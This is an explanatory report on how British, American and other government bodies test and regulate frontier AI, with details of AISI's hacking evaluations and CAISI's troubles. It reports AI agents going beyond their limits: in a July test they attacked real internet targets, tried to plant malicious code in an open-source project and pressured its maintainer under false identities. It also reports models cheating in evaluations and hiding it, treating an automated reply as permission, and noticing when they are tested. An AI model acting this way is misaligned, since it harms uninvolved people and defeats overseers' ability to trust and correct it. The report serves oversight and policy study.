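# What governments and regulators are doing about the safety and security risks of frontier AI

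## Which government bodies deal with frontier AI risk, and what can they do?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model may write software, answer questions about virology and work through long tasks on a computer. Firms based in the United States and China build most of the leading models, according to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Since 2023 governments have founded new bodies to examine these models, and older bodies such as cyber agencies, central banks and parliamentary committees have also taken an interest. Their powers differ widely. The European Commission can fine developers, while Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their public release, has no legal right to access them.

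"Frontier AI" is a loose term. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that more than 100 experts worked on, uses it to mean "particularly capable general-purpose AI". Lawmakers need a definition they can enforce, so they base theirs on the computing power used to train a model, the developer's revenue, or what the model can do in tests.

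Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, and anyone who copies them has the model. Most American developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model, but developers of open-weight models let anyone download them. Developers also add safeguards that make a released model refuse or block dangerous requests, and users look for jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get past those safeguards. An AI agent is a system that uses tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out a task over many steps, often with little human oversight.

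One of the three things governments mostly worry about is misuse, where people use a model to break into computers or make biological or chemical weapons. Developers share this worry. An Anthropic executive told British MPs that hacking was the immediate risk and that models might also help people make such weapons, LBC reported in *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*.

Agents that act outside their instructions are a separate problem, because they can cause harm that nobody intended. The Commons committee lists agents that broke out of test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards. Testers find these failures hard to catch. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) gives an example from the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, in which an evaluator who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight will miss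 a serious mistake it made while booking.

The remaining worry is theft of the model's weights. A thief can run the model without the filters on the developer's servers, train it to stop refusing requests, and keep it indefinitely.

### Five kinds of body

Testing institutes evaluate models but usually have no legal power over the companies that make them. The best known is AISI, a directorate of Britain's science department with its own researchers. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". For now, the new term covers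 the same technologies as the old one, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

A regulator can impose or enforce legal duties. The clearest example is the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. Britain has no equivalent for frontier models. The Commons committee wants one that is separate from AISI and can pause risky training, prohibit a release and suspend a service, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The case for this separation seems sound. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the result.

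Security agencies focus on how attackers could use AI. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in November 2026 that the country should prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, as the Cyprus Mail reported in *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). The same month, the Bank of England named frontier models as a risk, and its governor called for more international cooperation in testing them. The Bank has authority over banks and other financial firms, so it can influence AI developers mainly through their customers.

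Legislatures and other investigators make up the last kind. The Commons committee, for example, called in executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, questioned them in public, then published its list of ten gaps in British safeguards.

### What happens to a developer that says no

Governments have seven main instruments. In rising order of legal force, they are guidance, voluntary testing agreements, information demands, reporting duties, audits, fines and access restrictions. Legal force here means what the law can do to a company that refuses. It is a poor guide to how much a government learns, since some of the closest examinations of unreleased models happen under agreements that any developer can leave.

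Guidance is advice on good practice, which developers can ignore without breaking the law. AISI set out its priorities in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* in October 2026, and wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements". NIST has issued key practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. Some of this advice may become binding, because AISI hopes its best practice will feed into formal technical standards, which a legislature can write into law.

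Under a voluntary testing agreement, a developer gives a government institute access to a model, often before release. In the United States, developers frequently provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can measure capabilities that the safeguards would block, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026). Experts from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

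A developer that declines testing risks only its reputation and some official goodwill. In 2024 a Commons committee raised concerns about press reports that the British institute (AISI) could not access some models, although companies had agreed to testing the year before (Computer Weekly, *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*). If the reports were right, no law allowed anyone to penalise the companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that AISI's access still depends on the companies' goodwill and has come under threat.

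An information demand is a legal order to produce documents or answer questions, and a company that refuses risks a fine or a court order. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, can make such demands of AI developers, as it can of other companies. Committees of the US Congress can issue subpoenas and refer those who refuse for prosecution. A Commons committee can also summon witnesses, but it can do little beyond publicly embarrassing those who don't appear.

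A reporting duty requires developers to tell the authority about certain events without being asked. This matters most for agent incidents, in which an agent takes significant actions that its operator did not instruct and that breach the operator's limits, because the company may be the only one that knows. Failing to make a legally required report is itself a breach, typically punishable by a fine. Britain has no such duty for frontier developers. The Commons committee wants one that also covers near misses, which are events that stopped short of an incident but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

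Audits can be required by law or voluntary. Bengio and colleagues define an audit as a formal review of whether an organisation complies with relevant standards, policies or procedures, carried out by its own staff or by an independent third party. The voluntary commitments that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 include independent external audits. The Associated Press notes that companies can also limit what outside evaluators see or choose not to use them. If a statute requires the audit, a developer that shuts out the auditor breaks the law, and the regulator does not have to prove that the model is dangerous, which is a large advantage for a public body with few engineers.

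Regulators rely on fines to enforce information demands, reporting duties and statutory audits, so the size of the fines matters. The EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's law on frontier developers allows up to $1 million per violation, which the largest developers could easily afford. A company that refuses to pay faces enforcement through the courts.

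The strongest power a government body can have is to order a developer to delay a model's release, limit who may use it, or withdraw it. A developer that defies such an order risks an injunction and further penalties, and under some laws, such as American export controls, its executives risk prosecution. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities in the same year that Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary review of new models. According to the parliamentary human rights committee whose findings ITPro summarised in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, British regulators can neither test a system before release nor block it. Orders to restrict access work only while the developer still controls the model, and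 nobody can reliably recall copies of an open-weight model once people have downloaded them.

### From "safety" to "security", 2023–2025

Most of the testing institutes originated with the British government's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The governments there declared that particular risks arise at the frontier of AI and commissioned the scientific review that Yoshua Bengio chairs. Leading companies agreed to let governments test their models before release. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute the same month, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries that have since set up similar organisations.

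Two days before the summit opened, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It led to an American AI Safety Institute within NIST and instructed the Commerce Department to make developers of the largest models report on their training and safety tests. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement. The institute survived, but developers could refuse to work with it.

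Britain, meanwhile, repeatedly promised a law. In early 2024 the government accepted that voluntary measures would probably be inadequate for the risk from the most advanced systems. In January 2025 its successor said it would put the institute on a statutory footing and consult on binding rules for the most powerful models, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that there was still no legislative framework for frontier AI.

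Britain and the United States both removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025. On 14 February, Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, renamed the British institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and created a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. The American institute became CAISI on 3 June, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

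Britain's change of name from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute altered rather little. Kyle said that the institute's work would not change, and his statement to Parliament ten days later, *AI Security Institute* (2025), described the name as a better fit for priorities the team had always had. The statement also left open the possibility that the models themselves could be dangerous, as well as the people who misuse them. The AI Now Institute's critical response, *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, interpreted the new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a turn towards military and national-security use of AI. The institute did gain new partners in defence and policing, but the ministers' accounts give no sign that it dropped its tests for dangerous capabilities.

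The American change went further. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as hacking, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also told CAISI to assess foreign adversaries' AI systems and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by other governments. The list does not mention agents that exceed their instructions. The closest item is covert malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems. Brad Carson, who heads an advocacy group for AI regulation, nonetheless thought the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name, as MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He was right about the testing, since CAISI stayed inside NIST and kept working through voluntary agreements. Its remit under the 2026 name,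 on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is almost word for word the 2025 text with "SI" in place of "AI".

Some of the confusion comes from different uses of "security". Bengio and colleagues call a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, through misuse or malfunction, and secure if it withstands interference such as a cyberattack or a leak. By those definitions, testing whether a model helps someone build a weapon is safety work, which both institutes still do but now call security. The Congressional Research Service instead uses "safety" for instilling human values in AI and "security" for protecting AI from outside threats. The institutes had no legal power to compel developers before 2025, and they still have none under their new names.

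### The main bodies

| Body | Country | Kind | Legal power over developers | Strongest instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (AISI) | United Kingdom | Testing institute | No | Voluntary testing agreement |
| National Cyber Security Centre | United Kingdom | Security agency | No | Guidance |
| Bank of England | United Kingdom | Sector supervisor | No | Requirements on the financial firms that use the models |
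| House of Commons committees | United Kingdom | Legislature | Yes, to summon witnesses | Information demand |
| CAISI | United States | Testing institute | No | Voluntary testing agreement |
| National Security Agency | United States | Security agency | No | Voluntary testing under Executive Order 14409 |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (Commerce Department) | United States | Regulator | Yes | Restriction of access, through export licences |
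| Federal Trade Commission | United States | Regulator | Yes | Fine, for breach of its orders |
| Committees of Congress | United States | Legislature | Yes, by subpoena | Information demand |
| Attorney General of California | United States (state) | Regulator | Yes | Fine |
| AI Office of the European Commission | European Union | Regulator | Yes | Restriction of access |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | China | Regulator | Yes | Restriction of access |
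| Ministry of Science and ICT | South Korea | Regulator | Yes | Corrective order, with a fine behind it |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Japan | Testing institute | No | Guidance |

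## How does Britain's AI Security Institute test models, and what has it found?

AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. Most large Western developers agree, and AISI has published detailed results on how well their models can hack into computer networks. In July 2026, AI agents in one of AISI's own tests targeted people who were not involved in it.

### How a test works

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google give AISI early access to models under voluntary agreements, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in August 2026 that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. AISI lost some of this access for a time after a US request to withhold models from it. In October, ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*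 reported that AISI was again getting major American models before release.

AISI can download open-weight models and test them without anyone's permission. In July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found it worse at hacking than the leading closed American models. In a separate comparison, AISI estimated that two other open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the closed ones. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

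For a closed model, the developer often supplies a checkpoint, a version saved partway through development. AISI usually tests hacking ability with the developer's cyber classifiers switched off. These filters detect and block dangerous requests, so if they were on, a failed attack might show only that they had worked.

AISI then tries to draw out everything the model can do, which testers call elicitation. They connect the model to a scaffold, software that lets it run commands and work through many steps, and limit how many tokens, or fragments of words, it can read and write. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens on its shorter hacking tasks, so that it can compare models over several years, and up to 100 million on its longer simulated attacks. Recent models were still improving when they reached the larger limit, so their scores probably understate what a patient attacker with more money could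 achieve. A model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and AISI has run an experiment comparing ten ways of detecting this.

The hacking tasks come in two main forms. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to find a hidden piece of data by exploiting a weakness in a small, self-contained system. A cyber range is a whole simulated network, where the model must carry out dozens of linked steps. AISI also tests knowledge of biology and chemistry, persuasion, whether agents can copy themselves, and whether a model would sabotage safety research. The science department's announcement of AISI's first trends report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (DSIT, December 2025), said that models now beat PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and have helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would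 previously have been beyond them.

A high score can mislead if the model cheated by reaching the goal in a way the testers had not intended or had forbidden. Every model AISI checked for cheating attempted it. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, and often left no trace of it in their written reasoning. AISI therefore has to examine the full record of what an agent did, and has built software to help staff search these records.

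AISI tests safeguards separately by having its staff try to jailbreak the models. They look especially for universal jailbreaks, which get round a model's rules on many kinds of request. DSIT reported that the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. The added time helps prevent casual misuse, but a few hours of skilled work would not deter a well-funded group, and anyone who finds a universal jailbreak can share it.

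AISI reports weaknesses to the developer privately so the company can fix them before others find them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes quick feedback on the flaws government testers found and joint attacks on the company's safeguards against biological misuse. This work probably affects safety more directly than anything else AISI does, but outsiders can see little of it.

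AISI publishes blog posts, technical reports and the trends report. By late November 2026 it had published roughly a hundred blog posts, but only a handful evaluated a named model. If ministers are right that AISI sees almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, most of its test results remain private. AISI has good reason to withhold some of them, such as details that would help an attacker, but readers cannot tell whether the published results are typical.

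### Breaking into simulated networks

In 2023, models succeeded at under 9% of AISI's apprentice-level hacking tasks. By 2025, they succeeded at around half. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

The same evaluation included a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

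Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a range that simulates industrial control systems. It got stuck among the network's ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. Within weeks AISI had a newer checkpoint of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported these results in May and noted that a later version of a model can perform differently without any new release, which means a single test before release can go out of date while the model keeps the same name.

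Ten attempts are not many. One standard way to express the uncertainty is a 95% Wilson interval, which gives a range of plausible values for the true success rate. With k successes in n attempts, let p = k/n and z = 1.96. Then:

- centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)
- half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

For 3 successes in 10, the interval runs from about 11% to 60% (centre 0.356, half-width 0.248). For 6 in 10, it runs from about 31% to 83% (centre 0.572, half-width 0.260).

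The two intervals overlap heavily. If the April and May checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, chance would produce a gap of three or more about 37% of the time. The completion counts alone therefore do not establish that the newer checkpoint was better at The Last Ones, or how GPT-5.5 ranks against either version of Mythos Preview. The newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, which the earlier one never did, and this is some further evidence of improvement.

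Ten attempts can still show that an attack is possible, because that takes only one success. The exact rate also matters less if an attacker can keep trying. If the true success rate were 11%, the bottom of the interval for 3 in 10, ten independent attempts would produce at least one success about two-thirds of the time. On a real network, though, the early failures might alert the defenders.

AISI acknowledged that The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive tools, that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and that it started with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems and that its ability against well-defended ones was unknown. Some sceptics went further and thought that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. One of their arguments, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed the public evidence,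 is that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This is a good reason not to predict harm directly from test scores, but it doesn't show that the scores were wrong, since GPT-5.5's safeguards may have stopped attackers from using its hacking abilities.

AISI responded by spending five months building a harder test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two models had done so. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its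 completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

| Range | Model | Successful runs | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (newer checkpoint, May) | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (newer checkpoint, May) | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
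| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 74% to 100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, which is enough to show that it is reliable on this network despite the small sample. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

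The intervals measure only chance variation on one network, so they cannot show how far the result applies to others. Zero Energy also differed from a real company in several ways. Automated protection ran on its machines, but no security team was watching. AISI had turned off some Windows defences that did not work well in the simulation. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login details. The result therefore shows only what the models can do from a foothold inside a network. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

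Other conditions made the test harder than reality. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. That seems right, and the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is stronger evidence because all three models faced the same network and only the newer two got through.

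### How quickly the tasks are getting longer

AISI also measures progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, which AISI sets at 80%. A task's length is the time a skilled human would need to complete it. Its staff timed human experts on more than a third of the shorter hacking tasks and used expert estimates for the others. With 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

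AISI then fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date. If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. In November 2025 AISI put the doubling time at 8 months, or a factor of about 2.8 a year. In February 2026, two months after the government announced the eight-month figure to the public, AISI revised it to 4.7 months, or a factor of about 5.9 a year.

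Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than even the faster trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of an even faster trend, because its tasks had become too easy. The longest would take a human 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six, and GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five. Without the limit on tokens, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

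The estimated doubling time of 4.7 months looks fairly solid for the period it covers. Leaving out any one model gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from software engineering data from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The two sets of data cover many of the same companies' models, so they are not fully independent. A steady trend on self-contained exercises also can't be used to predict when a model will be able to break into a particular hospital or bank.

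### The July test that reached real people

On the morning of 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the institute's research systems. Agents that were supposed to be attacking a simulated network had been acting on the live internet since 25 July. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert.

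AISI had been comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that AISI had not authorised. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, which is software whose code anyone can inspect and reuse. It used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Agents also contacted other real people, and one left messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Because the runs influenced one another, the figure of nine in 43 does not reliably show how often Mythos 5 would behave like this in general.

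The agents did not break out of their sandbox, the isolated environment that separates them from AISI's other systems. As is common practice, AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the cyber classifiers. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. That mistake cannot fully explain the behaviour, because some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed.

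The instructions also left a gap. OpenAI says the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits. According to AISI, nobody had specifically told the agents to leave the rest of the internet alone, because this had not seemed necessary with earlier models. A human security tester would know, without being told, not to attack systems outside the exercise.

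AISI had some warning, because on 21 July, four days before the first of these actions, it had published its finding that models cheated in all its evaluations of hacking ability. It has since admitted that it did not reconsider the risks of internet access quickly enough as the models improved. It also relied on general security monitoring, which detected the traffic only after the agents had acted.

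AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because people were alert. The maintainer and the others the agents contacted had not agreed to take part in a government experiment, and while it was under way they could not tell it from a criminal attack. By removing the filters and adding internet access, AISI had built a system more dangerous than the product the public can buy, and that system needed stronger containment than it had.

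The incident suggests that testing isn't safer simply because a government does it, but it is only weak evidence against government testing itself. Developers ran into similar trouble that summer, and AISI disclosed the incident within about a week. AISI also learned something important from its failure, which gave it the clearest case it had seen of an agent deceiving people in the real world without being specifically prompted to. Still, AISI wrote the main public account of its own mistake, and it published that account before settling the scope of an independent review with METR. If Parliament ever gives AISI the right to demand access to models, it will also have to decide who inspects AISI.

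AISI said it would tighten its network controls, monitor tests as they run, and check that agents can solve each task in the intended way. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the new monitoring should be able to block an agent before it does harm. AISI ran the Zero Energy tests with the internet off, which protects outsiders but makes a test less realistic, since a human attacker would be online.

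### Does a model know that it is in a test?

In September AISI examined similar behaviour in a simulation. It gave models a security test and checked whether they attacked software outside the permitted scope. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had again switched off the classifiers that should block this activity. When it then tightened the instructions to permit attacks only on a list of local systems, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally attacked simulated internet targets.

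GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. The model sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking for permission is therefore a weak protection if nobody reads the request.

These results seem to conflict with the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the safety document that OpenAI published with the model, which describes it as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. The two findings could both be true, because OpenAI drew partly on a simulation based on the internal use of Codex, its coding agent, while AISI set a hacking task with the filters off. A model might behave better in everyday programming and worse when someone tells it to attack. If so, an average over ordinary work will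 hide the problem, which is a good reason to have an outside tester who chooses different tasks.

AISI considers the main limitation of the September test to be that a model may notice signs that it is in a simulation. It might then attack more freely because it assumes nobody will be harmed, or behave unusually well because it expects someone to be watching. The 29.2% is therefore not an estimate of how often GPT-6 Astra would do this in real use, where the rate could be higher or lower.

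Hiding a test from an agent is difficult. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment in which it placed an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent may also mistake the real world for a simulation, and may then be as dangerous as one that knows exactly what it is doing. In the July runs, AISI could not establish when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, or how far they believed that everything was part of the exercise.

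### The argument over a law

AISI still has no statutory right of access, although the Labour Party's election manifesto promised binding regulation of "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) recalled that promise and urged the government to keep it. In August 2026 Narayan defended the voluntary system and said ministers would consider regulation if the system stopped protecting the public.

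In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new AI bill because of the "scale and seriousness" of the threats to human rights, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. The committee's concerns extend well beyond hacking and frontier models, so its bill would do much more than give AISI's testing a legal basis.

The same month Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage British security because it can get round or disable the human authorities in charge. Officials would need to recognise such a system before anyone used it, so the ban would depend on uncertain tests like AISI's. The bill has little chance of passing because it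 is a private member's bill without government support.

In October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, replied that his plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. Incident reporting was only under consideration. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that AISI believed AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to control them, though this was not certain, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he sought an international agreement, asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, but did not announce an AI bill.

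The best argument for keeping AISI's testing voluntary is that AISI can change its tests faster than a law could. It moved from a range that no model had finished to one that it expected to last through 2026, and models beat both within the year. A law that specified the tests in detail would have been out of date before it took effect. Developers have also trusted AISI enough to let it switch off their filters and to give it a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview soon after the first. A company that expected a fine at the end of a test might involve its lawyers, hand over the minimum and stop discussing its problems openly.

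But trust works only while the developer wants to cooperate. AISI has already lost access once, and a company could withdraw just when it had most to hide. The developer also controls which version AISI sees and when. This is a particular weakness for models that companies use internally before release, because AISI concluded from the July runs that capable agents can cause harm inside research settings. When AISI finds something worrying, it can tell the developer, ministers and the public, but it cannot delay a release. Because AISI depends on companies' goodwill, it also has a reason to go easy on them in public. There is no clear sign that it has done so, and its report on GPT-6 Astra was unflattering, but most of its results are private.

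A British law would also have limits. Most of the developers are American, and any that disliked the terms could withhold a model from Britain while releasing it elsewhere. Washington might object too. The LabourList article proposes making AISI the regulator, which would give it more power but put developers' trust in it at risk. The better option seems to be a short law that gives AISI a right of access to the most capable models, including those in internal use, and lets its staff choose the tests. The separate regulator that the Commons committee proposed would deal with refusals. Developers that stopped cooperating would face a fine, though little would change for those that already cooperate.

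## How does the US federal government examine new models?

The US government examines unreleased models under two voluntary schemes. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has had agreements with developers since 2024. In June 2026 Executive Order 14409 added a separate review of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects military networks, decides which models the review covers. The US government makes less of this work public than Britain's does. White House officials reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its model assessments, and in September the government had still not published the new review's rules.

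### CAISI's tests

CAISI signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. The agreements gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service points out that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include all frontier developers. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. By then CAISI had renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit instructions from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and the administration's AI Action Plan.

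Besides testing models, CAISI does joint research with the developers and convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, through which national-security experts from other agencies give feedback. In the May announcement, NIST said CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced, unreleased models. The announcement did not list the models or explain what counted as an evaluation, so the total may include both long examinations and quick checks of a single skill.

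Like AISI, CAISI can test open-weight models without the developer's permission. According to NIST's list of CAISI news, it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and had already evaluated several earlier models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Such tests can help American officials judge how close Chinese developers are to American ones, which is part of the job Lutnick gave CAISI in 2025, but they can't stop a model from spreading once it has been released.

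NIST has also published a report on the statistics of testing, NIST AI 800-3, which argues that evaluators get more valid results if they state which statistical model they are using to analyse the scores. Suppose an AI model solves 30 of 50 hacking tasks. Its score on those tasks is 60%, but if the evaluator treats them as a sample of everything an attacker might try, 60% is only an estimate, and the evaluator has to report how far off it could be.

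Some of CAISI's work has little to do with new releases. It agreed to help the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, evaluate AI systems that federal agencies might buy. It is also working with the non-profit OpenMined to develop ways to evaluate a system while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Methods like these could help if a developer wants an outside test but won't let the testers see everything.

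### What happened to CAISI in 2026

In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, which was in a legal fight with the administration over a Pentagon contract. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. In November the head of NIST was still acting director, the Associated Press reported.

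NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May, while Fall was in charge. Edwards reported the announcement the next day, and a press-release service kept a copy. The announcement then disappeared from NIST's website, and the agency's list of CAISI news did not include it on 4 June. Transformer reported that the Commerce Department had removed it without explanation. White House officials ordered the removal while finishing the executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal article. The removal did not itself cancel the agreements, and CAISI was reportedly still testing frontier models in July.

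In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing. According to the same article, the instruction applied while agencies put the new order into effect. That reason should have weakened in August, when the White House finished the rules for the review. Congress started asking about the missing reports that month, and in November the Associated Press found that CAISI had still not resumed publishing its research. However, the findings of its joint test of Kimi K3 with AISI are public, and NIST issued guidance on agent incidents in October.

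The Associated Press found that CAISI officials have also been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the administration could alter or suppress findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence, and perhaps more funding than its current $10 million a year. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a result, but CAISI publishes so little that outsiders would have trouble noticing.

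The evidence for these events varies in quality:

| Claim | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| CAISI signed three agreements in May | NIST's own announcement |
| The announcement came down | Its absence from NIST's website |
| The White House ordered the removal | Unnamed people familiar with the matter |
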